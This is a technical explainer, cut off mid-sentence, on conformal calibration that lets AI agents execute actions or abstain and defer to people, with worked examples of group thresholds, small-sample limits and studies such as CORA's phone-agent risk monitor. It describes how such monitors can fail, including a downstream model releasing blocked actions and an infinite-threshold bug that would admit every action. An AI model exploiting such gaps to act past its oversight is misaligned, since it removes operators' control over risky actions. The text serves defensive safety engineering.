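# Conformal calibration for rare actions: falling back to coarser groups or abstaining

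## How conformal calibration decides whether an action may be executed

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that put an error guarantee on the output of any predictive model, with few assumptions about the data. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, say that Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed the framework from 1996 to 1999. Most applications attach a set of plausible answers to a prediction. A newer use is in systems that act, such as software agents that send messages and move money, robots, and clinical decision rules. Such a system needs a way to decide, at each step, whether its proposed action may run without a person checking it first. Conformal calibration uses past cases to compute a threshold for this decision that keeps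 the error rate within a limit the operator chooses in advance.

When an office agent proposes to pay an invoice, for example, a separate model scores the proposal, and a higher score means a less trustworthy action. If the score is at or below the threshold, the system makes the payment. Otherwise it abstains, which can mean blocking the payment, deferring it or passing it to a person. The share of cases in which the system acts is its participation.

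The threshold comes from a calibration set of past proposals that people have labelled as right or wrong and that were kept out of the model's training data. Raw scores are not enough to set it, because proposals scored 0.03 are not necessarily wrong 3% of the time. Suppose the office agent has 2,000 labelled proposals and its owner sets an error budget, α, of 5%.

### Two ways to compute the threshold

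Split conformal prediction is the older method and the most widely used version of conformal prediction. ("Split" refers to the separation of training data from calibration data.) It scores pairs, each made of a case and a possible answer, and the score is high when the answer fits the case badly. The steps are short:

1. Compute the score of the true answer for each of the n calibration cases.
2. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest.
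3. Take as threshold the score at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new case, keep every possible answer whose score is at or below the threshold. These answers form the prediction set.

With 2,000 cases and a 5% budget, the rank is 2,001 × 0.95 = 1,900.95, rounded up to 1,901. The prediction set then contains the true answer with probability at least 95%. This probability is called the coverage, and it exceeds 1−α by at most 1/(n+1) when the scores have no ties. The guarantee holds even if the model is bad, but the sets are then larger and less useful.

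For the invoice, the possible answers are "this payment is right" and "this payment is wrong". The agent could pay only when the prediction set contains just "right". If it then makes a wrong payment, the set has missed the true answer, which happens at most 5% of the time.

Conformal risk control reaches the same place more directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, replaced the question of whether a set contains the true answer with any bounded loss that can only fall as the procedure becomes more cautious. For an action the natural loss is 1 if the system executes the action and it is wrong, and 0 otherwise. Lowering the threshold can only remove errors of this kind, so the condition holds. The rule is to pick the largest threshold for which

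(errors let through + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

To set the office agent's threshold, the method sorts the 2,000 labelled proposals by score and counts errors from the lowest score upward. The rule requires (errors + 1) to be at most 2,001 × 0.05 = 100.05, so the threshold may let through at most 99 errors. If no threshold satisfies the inequality, the method uses its most cautious setting, which here means abstaining on everything.

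The added 1 stands for the new action, whose label is not yet known. If it were known, we could add the action to the calibration set and choose the largest threshold that lets through errors in at most a share α of the n+1 cases. As long as the new case is statistically no different from the others, its expected loss under that threshold is the average over all n+1 cases, which is at most α. The actual rule counts the new case as an error, so its threshold is never looser than this hypothetical one, and its expected loss is also at most α. A full proof also has to handle ties and jumps. Angelopoulos and colleagues also show that with miscoverage as the loss, the rule gives exactly the split conformal threshold, so split conformal prediction is a special case of this method.

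The guarantee is an average over the random draws of the calibration set and the new action, so an unlucky calibration set can still produce a threshold whose true error rate is above 5%. Some methods provide a stronger guarantee that, with probability at least 1−δ over calibration sets, the threshold's true error rate is at most 5%, where δ is a small failure probability.

### What the guarantee assumes

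Both methods assume exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint distribution. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that once the unordered collection of values is fixed, every order is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank among the n+1 scores, and split conformal prediction derives its rank from this fact. Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independent draws from one distribution, because it also holds for draws without replacement from a finite pool, which are not independent.

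Exchangeability is still a strong assumption for an agent. Consecutive steps of one task depend on each other, and the mix of tasks changes when the agent gets new users or new software. Neither problem shows up in the calibration arithmetic. The inequality can hold exactly on the 2,000 old cases but isn't guaranteed to hold on next month's if the work is different.

### Two error rates that are easy to confuse

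The loss above counts actions that are both executed and wrong, as a share of all cases, including those in which the system abstained. This is the joint rate. A person who hears that an agent has a 5% error rate will more likely think of something else, the share of errors among the actions that the agent executed. The two differ by a factor:

joint rate = error rate among executed actions × participation.

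Suppose the office agent's threshold admits 1,900 of the 2,000 calibration cases, and 99 of those admitted are errors. The joint rate is 99/2,000, or 4.95%, and the error rate among executed actions is 99/1,900, or 5.2%, which is close enough. Now suppose the scoring model is poor and the threshold admits only 500 cases, again with 99 errors. The joint rate is still 4.95%, but almost one in five executed actions is wrong.

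A system that always abstains never executes a wrong action, so its joint rate is zero and it satisfies any budget. Its error rate among executed actions is undefined because it executes none. Since a system can meet a budget on the joint rate by acting less often, the joint rate means little unless participation is reported with it.

Conformal risk control can't be applied directly to the error rate among executed actions, because it needs a loss that moves in one direction as the threshold becomes stricter, and this rate can rise or fall. If the most trusted action in the calibration set is wrong, a threshold that admits only that action has an error rate of 100%, and admitting 19 correct actions after it lowers the rate to 5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without a loss that moves in one direction, the rule can miss its budget by an arbitrary amount. They offer a repair that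 replaces each loss with its worst value at any stricter threshold. This repair doesn't help with errors among executed actions, written in the form given below, because every correct action then carries a loss of at least α. The average can never get under the budget, so the system abstains on everything.

Two other methods work better. In one, Angelopoulos and Bates treat the number of errors among executed calibration cases as a binomial count and compute an upper confidence limit for the error rate at each threshold. They start from the strictest threshold and loosen it while the limit stays within α. If the cases are drawn independently, the true error rate among executed actions is then within α with probability 1−δ.

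*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) takes a second, more recent route and rewrites the target as an ordinary expected loss. The loss is 1 for an executed wrong action, 0 for an executed correct action, and α for an abstention. If the system sometimes acts, keeping the expected loss at or below α is the same as keeping the error rate among executed actions at or below α. If it never acts, the expected loss is exactly α and the condition holds trivially. Because this loss is not monotone, the guarantee depends on the stability of the procedure, meaning how far the threshold moves when one case is removed from the calibration set. The bound on the expected loss loosens by 2·max(α, 1−α)·E[K]/(n+1), where n is the number of calibration cases and K is the largest number of ranks the threshold can shift when one case is removed. With 2,000 cases and α at 5%, an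 average K of 10 adds a little under one percentage point to the bound. Angelopoulos expects K to be small when the model ranks cases reasonably well and suggests estimating it by resampling the calibration data.

A certificate is a statement that a named error rate, over a named group of actions, is within budget under stated assumptions.

### CORA, a working execute-or-abstain rule

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, April 2026) already applies the rule to agents that operate phones, checking each action before it runs. The agent proposes a tap, a swipe or some typed text. A model called the Guardian then scores the action's risk between 0 and 1, based on the user's goal, the current screen and the action itself. Actions that score at or below the threshold run. The others go to a second model, the Diagnostician, which recommends asking the user to confirm, reconsidering the step or aborting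 the task. In one example, the agent is about to press a one-tap purchase button in an app store, and the system asks the user first.

CORA uses the risk-control inequality above, with the joint loss, to set one threshold for all kinds of action. It says that a budget of 1% ensures that, on average, "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful", but this describes the rate of harm among executed actions, which the inequality does not bound. The appendix defines both the joint rate and the rate among executed actions. It sets the latter to zero when nothing is executed, so a system that always abstains has a rate of zero on both measures.

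Confusing the two rates matters little when the system executes most actions. In a test on 1,075 held-out cases with a 5% budget, CORA executed 89.95% of actions and its harm rate was 2.42%. That is 26 harmful actions out of 1,075, or 2.7% of the 967 that ran. The choice of rate matters more on Harm-150, a set of 150 hand-written harmful tasks, where Feng and colleagues report a joint rate of 4.37% and a rate among executed actions of 5.34%. A 5% budget would lie between the two. Some caution is needed with these numbers because, for three baseline systems in the same comparison, the rate among executed actions is lower than the joint rate, which is impossible by definition. Harm-150 is also deliberately separate from the data used to set the threshold, so the exchangeability argument does not extend to it and the result is evidence about the system's behaviour under new conditions.

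In another of the paper's experiments, the Diagnostician's decisions also counted. At the same calibrated threshold, 93.30% of actions ran and harm rose to 5.67%, above the 5% target. The higher share of executed actions suggests that the Diagnostician released some actions that the threshold had stopped. The conformal guarantee applies to the threshold, so whatever happens to an action after abstention needs a separate check.

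Feng and colleagues also try to limit failures of exchangeability. They keep all steps from one stretch of activity on the same side of the calibration-test split, and they can give more weight to calibration cases from apps that are common in deployment. They do not claim that the weighting restores the original guarantee in general. The weighting also does not give a banking app its own threshold, so the same threshold still applies to a transfer and a harmless swipe.

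### When an average hides a bad group

A single threshold controls only the average error rate across all cases. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the ordinary guarantee can hold even if all errors fall in one group. Suppose that eight of the office agent's 2,000 labelled cases are payments to a payee the company has never paid before, and that all eight were wrong and had low scores. They account for only eight of the 99 errors the rule allows, so the overall certificate stands even though every payment the agent made to a new payee was a mistake.

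The standard remedy is group-conditional calibration, also known as Mondrian calibration. It divides the cases into action groups, such as payments or calendar entries, and sets a separate threshold in each. For a group g with n_g labelled cases, the risk-control rule becomes

(errors let through in g + 1) / (n_g + 1) ≤ α,

and the promise becomes one about new actions from group g. The proof carries over, since cases within a group are still exchangeable with each other. One practical condition is that the system must know the group before it decides. "Payment to a new payee" qualifies, because the proposal itself shows it. "Harmful payment" does not.

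The drawback is that each threshold is based on fewer cases, and some kinds of action are rare. The office agent, an invented example, has a group hierarchy, a four-level tree in which each group lies inside the one above it. An external write is any action that changes something outside the agent's own workspace, such as sending an email, submitting a form or paying a bill.

| Action group | Labelled cases |
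|---|---|
| All actions | 2,000 |
| External writes | 400 |
| Payments | 60 |
| Payments to a new payee | 8 |

Each count includes the counts below it, and the error budget is 5% at every level. A proposed payment to a new payee belongs to all four groups, so its threshold could come from any of them.

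## Why a small group cannot support a reliable threshold

The office agent has eight labelled payments to new payees, and no threshold computed from those eight alone can meet its 5% budget. The risk-control rule requires (errors + 1)/(8 + 1) to be at most 0.05. Even if the threshold lets through no errors, this ratio is 1/9, or 11.1%. The agent therefore abstains on every payment to a new payee, however good its scoring model is.

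Split conformal prediction breaks down in the same way. With a budget of 10% and eight calibration cases, the threshold should be the score at rank ⌈9 × 0.9⌉ = ⌈8.1⌉ = 9, but there are only eight scores. By convention, the threshold is then infinity, so the prediction set contains every possible answer. With nine cases, the rank is 10 × 0.9 = 9, and the threshold is the largest calibration score.

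The general condition is that the rank must not exceed n:

(n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n, which rearranges to n ≥ 1/α − 1.

A budget of 10% therefore needs at least nine cases, 5% needs 19 and 1% needs 99. A group of n cases cannot support a budget below 1/(n + 1), even when it contains no errors. This limit is the group's certification floor.

Programmers can easily misuse an infinite threshold. In a prediction set, it admits both "this payment is right" and "this payment is wrong", so the agent does not pay. But if a programmer copies it into a rule that executes every action scored at or below the threshold, the agent makes every payment. Angelopoulos and colleagues also assign an infinite threshold to a group with no calibration cases, so the same bug would let an agent execute any action of a kind that nobody has labelled.

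### How far one calibration set can miss

A group that reaches the minimum size gets a finite threshold, but the threshold can still be far off. Suppose we compute a threshold from one calibration set and apply it to unlimited new cases. The realised coverage is the share of those cases whose true answer is in the prediction set. It varies from one calibration set to the next, and the conformal guarantee applies only to its average.

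For independent cases with continuous scores, the distribution of realised coverage is known exactly. Angelopoulos and Bates credit the result to Vovk:

realised coverage ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋ and the brackets mean rounding down.

The realised coverage has a Beta distribution, one of a family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. Conformal prediction uses only the ranks of the scores, so we can replace each score by its percentile in the whole population. These percentiles are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The realised coverage is the percentile of the threshold, so it is the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers, which has a Beta distribution.

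With nine cases and a 10% budget, coverage follows a Beta(9, 1) distribution, whose mean is the target of 0.90. The threshold is the largest of the nine scores, so coverage falls below 80% only when all nine scores come from the lowest 80% of the population. The probability of that is 0.8⁹, or about 13%. The probability that coverage falls below 70% is about 4%.

| Calibration cases | Average coverage | Standard deviation | Chance that coverage is below 80% |
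|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90.0% | 9.0 points | 13% |
| 100 | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | 0.9 points | practically zero |

The spread in coverage shrinks with the square root of n, the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases. With 1,000 cases, coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%. Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 cases sufficient for most purposes, but few kinds of agent action will have that many labelled cases.

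More data reduces how far coverage falls below 90%, but does not make a shortfall rare. The chance of one rises from 39% with nine cases to about 48% with 1,000, because the distribution of coverage becomes more symmetric around its mean.

The joint error rate of an action threshold follows the same law if we rank only the wrong actions by score. With 60 payments and a 5% budget, the risk-control rule requires errors + 1 to be at most 61 × 0.05 = 3.05, so the threshold may let through two errors. If wrong payments are common enough to reach this limit, the true joint error rate follows Beta(3, 58). Its mean is 4.9%, but it exceeds 5% in 42% of calibration sets and exceeds 10% in about 5% of them. If wrong payments are rarer, the risk is smaller.

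A small group's threshold can also depend on one case. At a 10% budget, the conformal threshold for any group of nine to 18 cases is the group's largest score, so one unusual or mislabelled case can set it. Deleting any case from a group of nine makes the threshold infinite. With 1,000 cases, the threshold is the 901st smallest score, and deleting one case moves it by at most one rank. Moving the threshold by one rank changes coverage by about ten percentage points in a group of nine, and by about a tenth of a point in a group of 1,000.

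### Asking for a guarantee that usually holds

A guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets is reasonable for a vendor who supplies a thousand offices, each with its own calibration data. Some offices get a bad threshold and others a cautious one, but the average stays within budget. A company that calibrates its agent once and runs it for a year gets only one threshold, so it would rather know that this threshold is probably within budget.

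The stronger guarantee limits the probability that coverage falls below 1−α to δ. Angelopoulos and colleagues obtain it for split conformal prediction by running the usual method at a smaller budget α′, which they choose using the Beta distribution of coverage. The gap between α and α′ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the method must be much more cautious in a small group than in a large one.

This version also requires independent cases. Exchangeability was enough for the average guarantee, but here the empirical distribution of the calibration scores must approach the true distribution as n grows, and that may not happen when exchangeable cases depend on each other.

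*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same kind of guarantee for engineering models that replace slow simulations. Its motivating case resembles the agent's because an aircraft designer wants a separate error estimate for each region of the aircraft, and some regions have very little data. The user sets a minimum coverage and a confidence level, and the method finds the lowest rank whose Beta distribution meets both.

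They tested the idea on synthetic errors, with 10,000 simulated calibration sets. With 100 cases and a nominal coverage of 90%, around 46% of ordinary conformal predictors had a realised coverage below 90%, and around 10% were below 86%. To have 95% confidence of at least 90% coverage, the method must use the 96th score instead of the 91st. Average coverage then rises to about 95%, and the prediction intervals become wider. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues suggest lowering the minimum coverage or the confidence if the intervals become too wide to be useful. (Anyone implementing the method should start from the stated guarantee, because the printed equation for the search sets the chance of falling short to 95% where it should be 5%.)

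With 28 or fewer calibration cases, no finite threshold gives the promised 95% confidence of at least 90% coverage, so the interval has to be infinite. The most cautious finite threshold is the largest score. With n cases, its coverage is below 90% with probability 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 29. The paper therefore overstates the new guarantee when it describes it as relevant whatever the size of the calibration set.

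### The minimum size, and what happens when groups share δ

The same argument gives a minimum size for action thresholds. Suppose the true error rate at some threshold is just above α. The chance that n independent calibration cases contain no error anyway is about (1−α)ⁿ. A clean record is convincing only if this chance is at most δ, so

(1−α)ⁿ ≤ δ, which gives n ≥ ⌈ln δ / ln(1−α)⌉.

At α = δ = 0.1, the minimum is 22 cases, compared with nine for the average guarantee. At α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, it is 299, compared with 99. These minimums assume that the threshold lets through no errors, and each error raises them. At α = δ = 0.05, the minimum is 59 cases with no errors and 93 with one.

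The office agent's 60 payments are therefore just enough for a 5% budget at δ = 0.05, provided that the threshold lets through no wrong payment in the set. The threshold must be below the lowest-scored wrong payment. If the payment the model was most confident about is wrong, the agent abstains on all payments. Under the average guarantee, the threshold could have let through two wrong payments.

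The requirement is even stricter for the error rate among executed actions, because n is then only the number of cases that pass the threshold. At least 59 of the 60 payments would have to pass, and none of those could be wrong.

The agent has four groups, and if each has its own threshold with a 5% chance of exceeding its budget, the chance that at least one of them does so can be as high as 20%. This follows from the union bound, which states that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The bound holds even though the four groups overlap. The Bonferroni correction therefore gives each of k groups a failure probability of δ/k, so that all k certificates hold together with probability at least 1−δ.

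With four groups, δ/k is 0.0125 and the minimum rises from 59 cases to 86, so the 60 payments are no longer enough. The table gives each group's certification floor under the three guarantees.

| Action group | Labelled cases | Floor on average | Floor at δ = 0.05 | Floor at δ = 0.05 shared by four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 2,000 | 0.05% | 0.15% | 0.22% |
| External writes | 400 | 0.25% | 0.75% | 1.1% |
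| Payments | 60 | 1.6% | 4.9% | 7.0% |
| Payments to a new payee | 8 | 11.1% | 31% | 42% |

When groups share δ, the number of cases each one needs grows only logarithmically with the number of groups. An agent with 100 groups would need 149 error-free cases in each at a 5% budget, about two and a half times the 59 needed for one group. But dividing the same data into 100 groups leaves far fewer cases in each.

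An operator needs the correction to claim that all four thresholds are within budget, but not to make a claim about payments alone. Payments to a new payee miss the 5% budget under every version, so they need more labelled cases or a threshold calibrated together with related groups.

### Evidence from surgical video

A study of keyhole gallbladder removal shows the difference between the two guarantees. Before the surgeon clips and cuts, three anatomical criteria, together known as the critical view of safety, should be visible. In *When accuracy hides risk*, Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026) studied software that analyses the video and either confirms that the view has been achieved (the action) or asks the surgeon to verify it (the abstention). In this study, a high score favours acting.

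The data were 1,000 videos from 54 institutions in 24 countries, each covering the 90 seconds before the first clip. Three experts from a pool of 20 rated each video, and their majority vote on each criterion determined whether the view was sufficient. The researchers used 700 videos for development and calibration and held back 300 for a single test. They fixed the protocol and thresholds before downloading the test labels, and set both α and δ to 0.1.

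They limit the rate of false confirmations among videos in which the view was insufficient. Unlike both error rates in the previous section, this rate excludes videos in which confirming would have been right.

The group of most concern was the disputed videos, which the panel's verdict made insufficient although one of the three experts had judged the view sufficient. There were 135 of them among the 495 insufficient development videos. The study compared four ways to set the threshold:

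- Standard conformal calibration limits the false-confirmation rate over all insufficient videos, on average over calibration sets.
- A high-probability version limits the same overall rate with probability 1−δ.
- Group-wise conformal calibration computes an average-type threshold for each group and uses the strictest one for every video.
- The certified rule does the same with high-probability thresholds.

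The last two use one threshold for everybody because nobody knows during an operation whether a panel would later disagree about the video. They protect the overall rate, the disputed videos, and six groups defined by equipment vendor or country. They also limit confirmations made before the view is visible.

To compare the rules, Xiang and colleagues drew 1,000 resampled calibration sets from the 700 development videos and treated those 700 as the true population. They did this for two scoring models, one that scores each frame and one that also uses the sequence of frames. The table shows how often each rule exceeded at least one limit and the average share of sufficient videos it confirmed on time.

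| Rule | Exceeded some limit, frame model | Exceeded some limit, sequence model | Confirmed on time, frame model | Confirmed on time, sequence model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal | 100% | 100% | 33.7% | 32.9% |
| High-probability, overall rate only | 100% | 100% | 32.5% | 31.8% |
| Group-wise conformal | 31.8% | 19.1% | 17.8% | 23.5% |
| Certified | 1.6% | 0.2% | 12.7% | 17.3% |

The second row shows that a high-probability guarantee on the overall rate does not protect the disputed videos, so that group needs its own calibration. Group-wise calibration removes most of that problem but still breaks at least one limit in 19–32% of calibrations, because each threshold meets its limit only on average. The certified rule breaks a limit in well under 10% of calibrations, the maximum δ allows, but it makes roughly a quarter fewer on-time confirmations than group-wise calibration.

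This evidence is limited because the calibration sets came from the same 700 videos that served as the population, and Xiang and colleagues call the exercise an illustration. The 300 test videos offer a harder check, but they contain only 39 disputed cases. With the frame model, standard calibration falsely confirmed eight of the 39, while the group-wise and certified rules falsely confirmed two each. The group-wise rule looked better than the certified rule on this model because it confirmed 11 of the 62 sufficient videos on time, compared with six. With the sequence model, however, it falsely confirmed six disputed videos, or 15%, and the certified rule three. The group-wise test results were added later and were not part of the fixed protocol. A single test set shows how one calibration turned out, so it can't establish how often a rule fails over many calibrations.

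Even the certified rule is far from usable as a safety device. With the frame model, seven of its 15 confirmations on the test set were wrong. The share of wrong confirmations was this high, even though the rule met its limit on false confirmations among insufficient videos, because sufficient videos were scarce and it recognised few of them.

The main dataset has 135 disputed cases, enough for budgets of 10% and 5% but not for a 1% budget, which would require 230. Another surgical dataset the researchers considered has only 20 disputed development cases, two short of the 22 needed at α = δ = 0.1.

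The certified rule does not have to divide δ among its groups, because it uses one threshold for all of them. That threshold can break a limit only if the group that needs the strictest threshold wrongly passes its own test, which has probability at most δ. But because the groups share a threshold, if one protected group is below the minimum size, the rule never confirms anything in any group.

In a follow-up check, Xiang and colleagues calibrated five versions of the scoring model separately. Each threshold had its own guarantee at δ = 0.1, so the union bound guaranteed only that all five would hold at once with probability at least 1 − 5 × 0.1, or 50%. Each version had just 23 to 34 disputed videos for calibration, and the vendor and country groups were too small for any guarantee.

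### When sixty cases are worth fewer than sixty

All the minimum sizes above assume independent cases. In the surgical study, videos from the same hospital or with the same raters are related. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their binomial tests too optimistic. As a partial check, they recomputed the uncertainty on the test set by resampling whole countries instead of single videos.

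An agent's actions are likely to be related even more closely. Suppose the 60 labelled payments came from 12 episodes of five payments each. If the agent misread the supplier list at the start of an episode, all five payments could be wrong. In the extreme case, the payments in each episode are either all right or all wrong, so the 60 labels provide only 12 independent observations.

The clean record is then much weaker evidence. At a true error rate of 5%, the probability that 60 independent payments are all correct is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, which is why 60 cases just passed the test at δ = 0.05. For 12 independent episodes, the probability is 0.95¹², or 54%, so an agent slightly over its error budget could pass the same test more than half the time.

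Most real cases will fall between these extremes. If each episode contains m payments and any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of the observed error rate is 1 + (m−1)ρ times what it would be for independent payments. Dividing n by this factor gives an effective sample size. With five payments per episode and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, and the 60 payments carry about as much information as 20 independent ones. At δ = 0.05, the floor for 20 cases is 14%. The effective sample size is only a rough guide, because matching the variance does not reproduce the exact probability of a clean record.

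The average guarantee is also weakened, because it requires the new payment to be exchangeable with every calibration payment. A payment from a new episode is not exchangeable with one that has four closely related payments in the data. CORA splits its data so that related steps don't leak into the test, but the steps within the calibration set still depend on each other.

A cautious operator can count episodes instead of actions, for example by drawing one payment at random from each episode. The office agent would then have 12 payments to calibrate on. The floor for the weaker, average-type guarantee would be 1/13, or 7.7%, which already exceeds the 5% budget. To meet the budget at δ = 0.05, the company would need labelled payments from at least 59 separate episodes, with no errors let through.

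## How finely to divide the calibration data

The office agent has few calibration cases for payments to new payees, so it could take their threshold from a coarser level of its group hierarchy. That level has more cases, but most are other kinds of action, which the scoring model may rank more accurately than it ranks payments to new payees.

### The two parts of the error

Let F_g(q) be the share of cases in group g whose true answer scores at most q. If q is the threshold, F_g(q) is the coverage in that group, and the target is 1−α. Suppose that the threshold comes from a pool of N cases from many groups. Write q_pool for the threshold that unlimited pooled data would give, and q̂_pool for the one that the N cases actually give. The coverage error in group g then splits into two parts:

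F_g(q̂_pool) − (1−α) = [F_g(q_pool) − (1−α)] + [F_g(q̂_pool) − F_g(q_pool)].

The first bracket is the pooling bias. It is fixed, because it is the error that would remain with unlimited pooled data. The second bracket is sampling error, which shrinks as the pool grows. Its standard deviation is about

(f_g / f_pool) × √(α(1−α)/N),

where f_g and f_pool are the densities of scores at the threshold in the group and in the pool. The ratio matters because moving the threshold slightly changes coverage more in a group that has many scores close to it. If the group uses its own n_g cases instead, the pooling bias disappears and the standard deviation is about √(α(1−α)/n_g).

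With a 10% budget, a group of 20 cases and a pool of 1,000, the Beta distribution of coverage gives a standard deviation of 6.3 percentage points for the group's own threshold and 0.95 points for the pooled one, if the densities match. Mean squared error is the squared bias plus the squared standard deviation. By that measure, the pooled threshold is better as long as its bias is below about six points in either direction. For example, it would still be better if the group's true coverage under it were 85% instead of 90%.

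### Why mean squared error is the wrong test for a certificate

Suppose the bias is in fact minus five points. The two thresholds then compare as follows.

| | Group's own 20 cases | Pool of 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage in the group | 90.5% | 85% |
| Standard deviation | 6.3 points | 0.95 points |
| Typical (root mean squared) error | 6.3 points | 5.1 points |
| Chance that coverage is below 90% | 39% | practically 100% |
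| Chance that coverage is below 80% | 7% | practically zero |

The pooled threshold has the smaller typical error, but it under-covers the group in almost every calibration. The group's own threshold varies widely but still meets the 90% target on average, because the conformal rank allows for sampling variation. The pooled calculation ignores which group each case belongs to, so it does not correct the bias. Adding pooled data only concentrates the group's coverage more tightly around 85%.

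Mean squared error also penalizes a coverage bias of plus five points as much as one of minus five, even though only under-coverage invalidates the certificate. Over-coverage makes the system abstain more often than it needs to.

The last row of the table is the best argument for pooling. If the group is calibrated on its own 20 cases, about one calibration in 14 leaves its coverage below 80%, and an operator who calibrates only once might well prefer the steady 85% from pooling. But the operator would have to know that pooling gives 85%, and 20 cases are hardly enough to tell. Using them to estimate the pooled threshold's coverage in the group gives a standard error of eight points, which is larger than the bias we are looking for.

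A separate threshold for each group can also leave part of the loss budget α unused, which means unnecessary abstentions. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (Aldirawi and Guo, 2026) gives a lower limit as well as an upper one for the expected loss in each group. If the loss is 0 or 1, no scores are tied, and the least cautious threshold would use up the budget, the expected loss lies between α − 2/(n_g + 1) and α, where n_g is the number of calibration cases in the group. At most 0.2 percentage points of the budget go unused with 1,000 cases, 3.3 points with 60, and 9.5 points with 20, which is nearly all of a 10% budget.

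Some of this loss comes from rounding. With 39 cases and a 5% error budget, the conformal threshold is the 38th score and average coverage is exactly 95%. With 38 cases, the threshold is still the 38th score, which is now the largest, and average coverage rises to 97.4%, leaving about half the error budget unused. Aldirawi and Guo prove that, for loss functions that drop from 1 to 0 at distinct thresholds, no deterministic rule that ignores the order of the calibration cases can avoid this rounding loss across all distributions.

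An operator also can't keep dividing the calibration data until every case has its own group. *pintervals* (2026), a paper on an R package for prediction intervals, cites a result by Lei and Wasserman that conformal prediction can't guarantee exact coverage for each individual input.

### What a coarse certificate guarantees for a rare action

Since the bias is so hard to measure, we can ask how bad it could be while the pooled certificate still holds. Let the rare group make up a share p of the pool, and let r_g and r_rest be the joint error rates in the group and in the rest of the pool. The certificate guarantees that

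p × r_g + (1 − p) × r_rest ≤ α.

Error rates cannot be negative, so p × r_g is at most α, and therefore

r_g ≤ α/p.

The group reaches this limit if it contains all the errors in the pool, so no better bound follows from the pooled certificate alone. (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, prove the same bound for the arguments of an agent's tool calls.)

For the office agent's payments to new payees, a 5% certificate at each level gives the following bounds.

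| Level of the certificate | Share of new-payee payments | Bound on their joint error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 8 of 60, or 13.3% | 37.5% |
| External writes | 8 of 400, or 2% | None (the formula gives 250%) |
| All actions | 8 of 2,000, or 0.4% | None (the formula gives 1,250%) |

Only the certificate on payments limits these errors, and an error rate as high as its 37.5% bound is plausible. If both errors that the rule allows among the 60 payments were on payments to new payees, the error rate on those eight payments would be 25%. The share p is also estimated from few cases. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 24%, so the bound could be anywhere from 21% to 72%.

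If the combined error rate of the other payments is known to be at least 3%, they use up at least 2.6 points of the 5% error budget. New-payee payments can then account for at most 2.4 points, which lowers the bound on their error rate to 2.4/13.3, or 18%.

The company could instead tighten the pooled budget enough to keep new-payee errors within 5%. The budget for all payments would have to be 5% × 13.3%, or 0.67%, but 60 payments cannot support a budget below 1.6%. The external writes would need a budget of 0.1% but cannot support one below 0.25%, and all 2,000 actions would need 0.02% but cannot support one below 0.05%.

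The shortfall is the same at every level, for a reason. A pool of N cases can support the tightened budget only if 1/(N + 1) ≤ αp. Substituting p = n_g/N gives

n_g ≥ N / ((N + 1)α),

which is almost exactly 1/α. At a 5% budget, the pool must contain 20 payments to new payees, one more than the group would need for a threshold of its own. Pooled cases thus do nothing to reduce the number of rare cases required, unless there is some reason to believe that the groups behave alike.

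### Whether finer groups capture real differences

How similar groups are depends on the data. In *DreamLedger*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied this in robots that plan with a world model, a learned model that predicts what will happen next. Their system logs each prediction the robot relies on and later marks it as right or wrong. It groups the predictions by operating condition (such as open or cluttered surroundings), by region and by how far ahead they extend. The robot uses a group's past success rate to help decide whether to trust the next prediction in that group.

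In an offline analysis, they divided the same logs in several ways and ranked predictions by trustworthiness, using only each group's past success rate. The table gives the failure rate averaged over all levels of participation, so lower is better. It covers about 11,000 predictions from each of three world models of different quality in a simulated navigation task.

| Grouping | Strong model | Medium model | Weak model |
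|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 0.202 | 0.163 | 0.333 |
| Condition | 0.137 | 0.086 | 0.307 |
| Condition and time ahead | 0.131 | 0.085 | 0.302 |
| Condition, region and time ahead | 0.129 | 0.080 | 0.296 |
| Random groups | 0.201 | 0.184 | 0.343 |

Random groups were no better than a single group, so the gain came from what the members of each group had in common, not from the number of groups. Nearly all of the gain came from the first division, by condition. Each later division improved the result by 0.006 or less, with confidence intervals of about ±0.02, although Li and colleagues report a steady improvement at every step.

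The test also favours grouping, because with one group every prediction gets almost the same estimate and there is little to rank by. The results do show that failure rates differ between conditions, and a pooled threshold is likely to be biased when they do. A system with a good score for each individual action might gain much less from the same groups.

### What smaller samples cost

Li and colleagues also measured calibration error, the average gap between the estimated and observed success rates. On a smaller log of 540 predictions from a simulated drone, going from one group to 39 improved the ranking figure from 0.310 to 0.221 but raised calibration error from 2.5 to 8.1 percentage points. The median group had only four or five predictions. On the larger navigation logs, calibration error stayed between 0.7 and 3 points at every level of grouping, so fine groups barely hurt calibration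 once there were enough data. The drone log is too small to distinguish the effect of real groups from that of random ones. Random groups had a ranking figure of 0.251, with a confidence interval that overlaps those of both the single group and the full division.

These success rates are estimates without an error guarantee. When a method demands statistical proof before it acts, small samples can cost it every certificate it had. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a World Model Move?*, tested a rule that either updates a forecast or keeps the last observed value. For each group, the rule takes the average improvement from updating on the calibration data and subtracts a margin for sampling error. It updates only in groups where the result is positive. For losses between 0 and 1, the margin is

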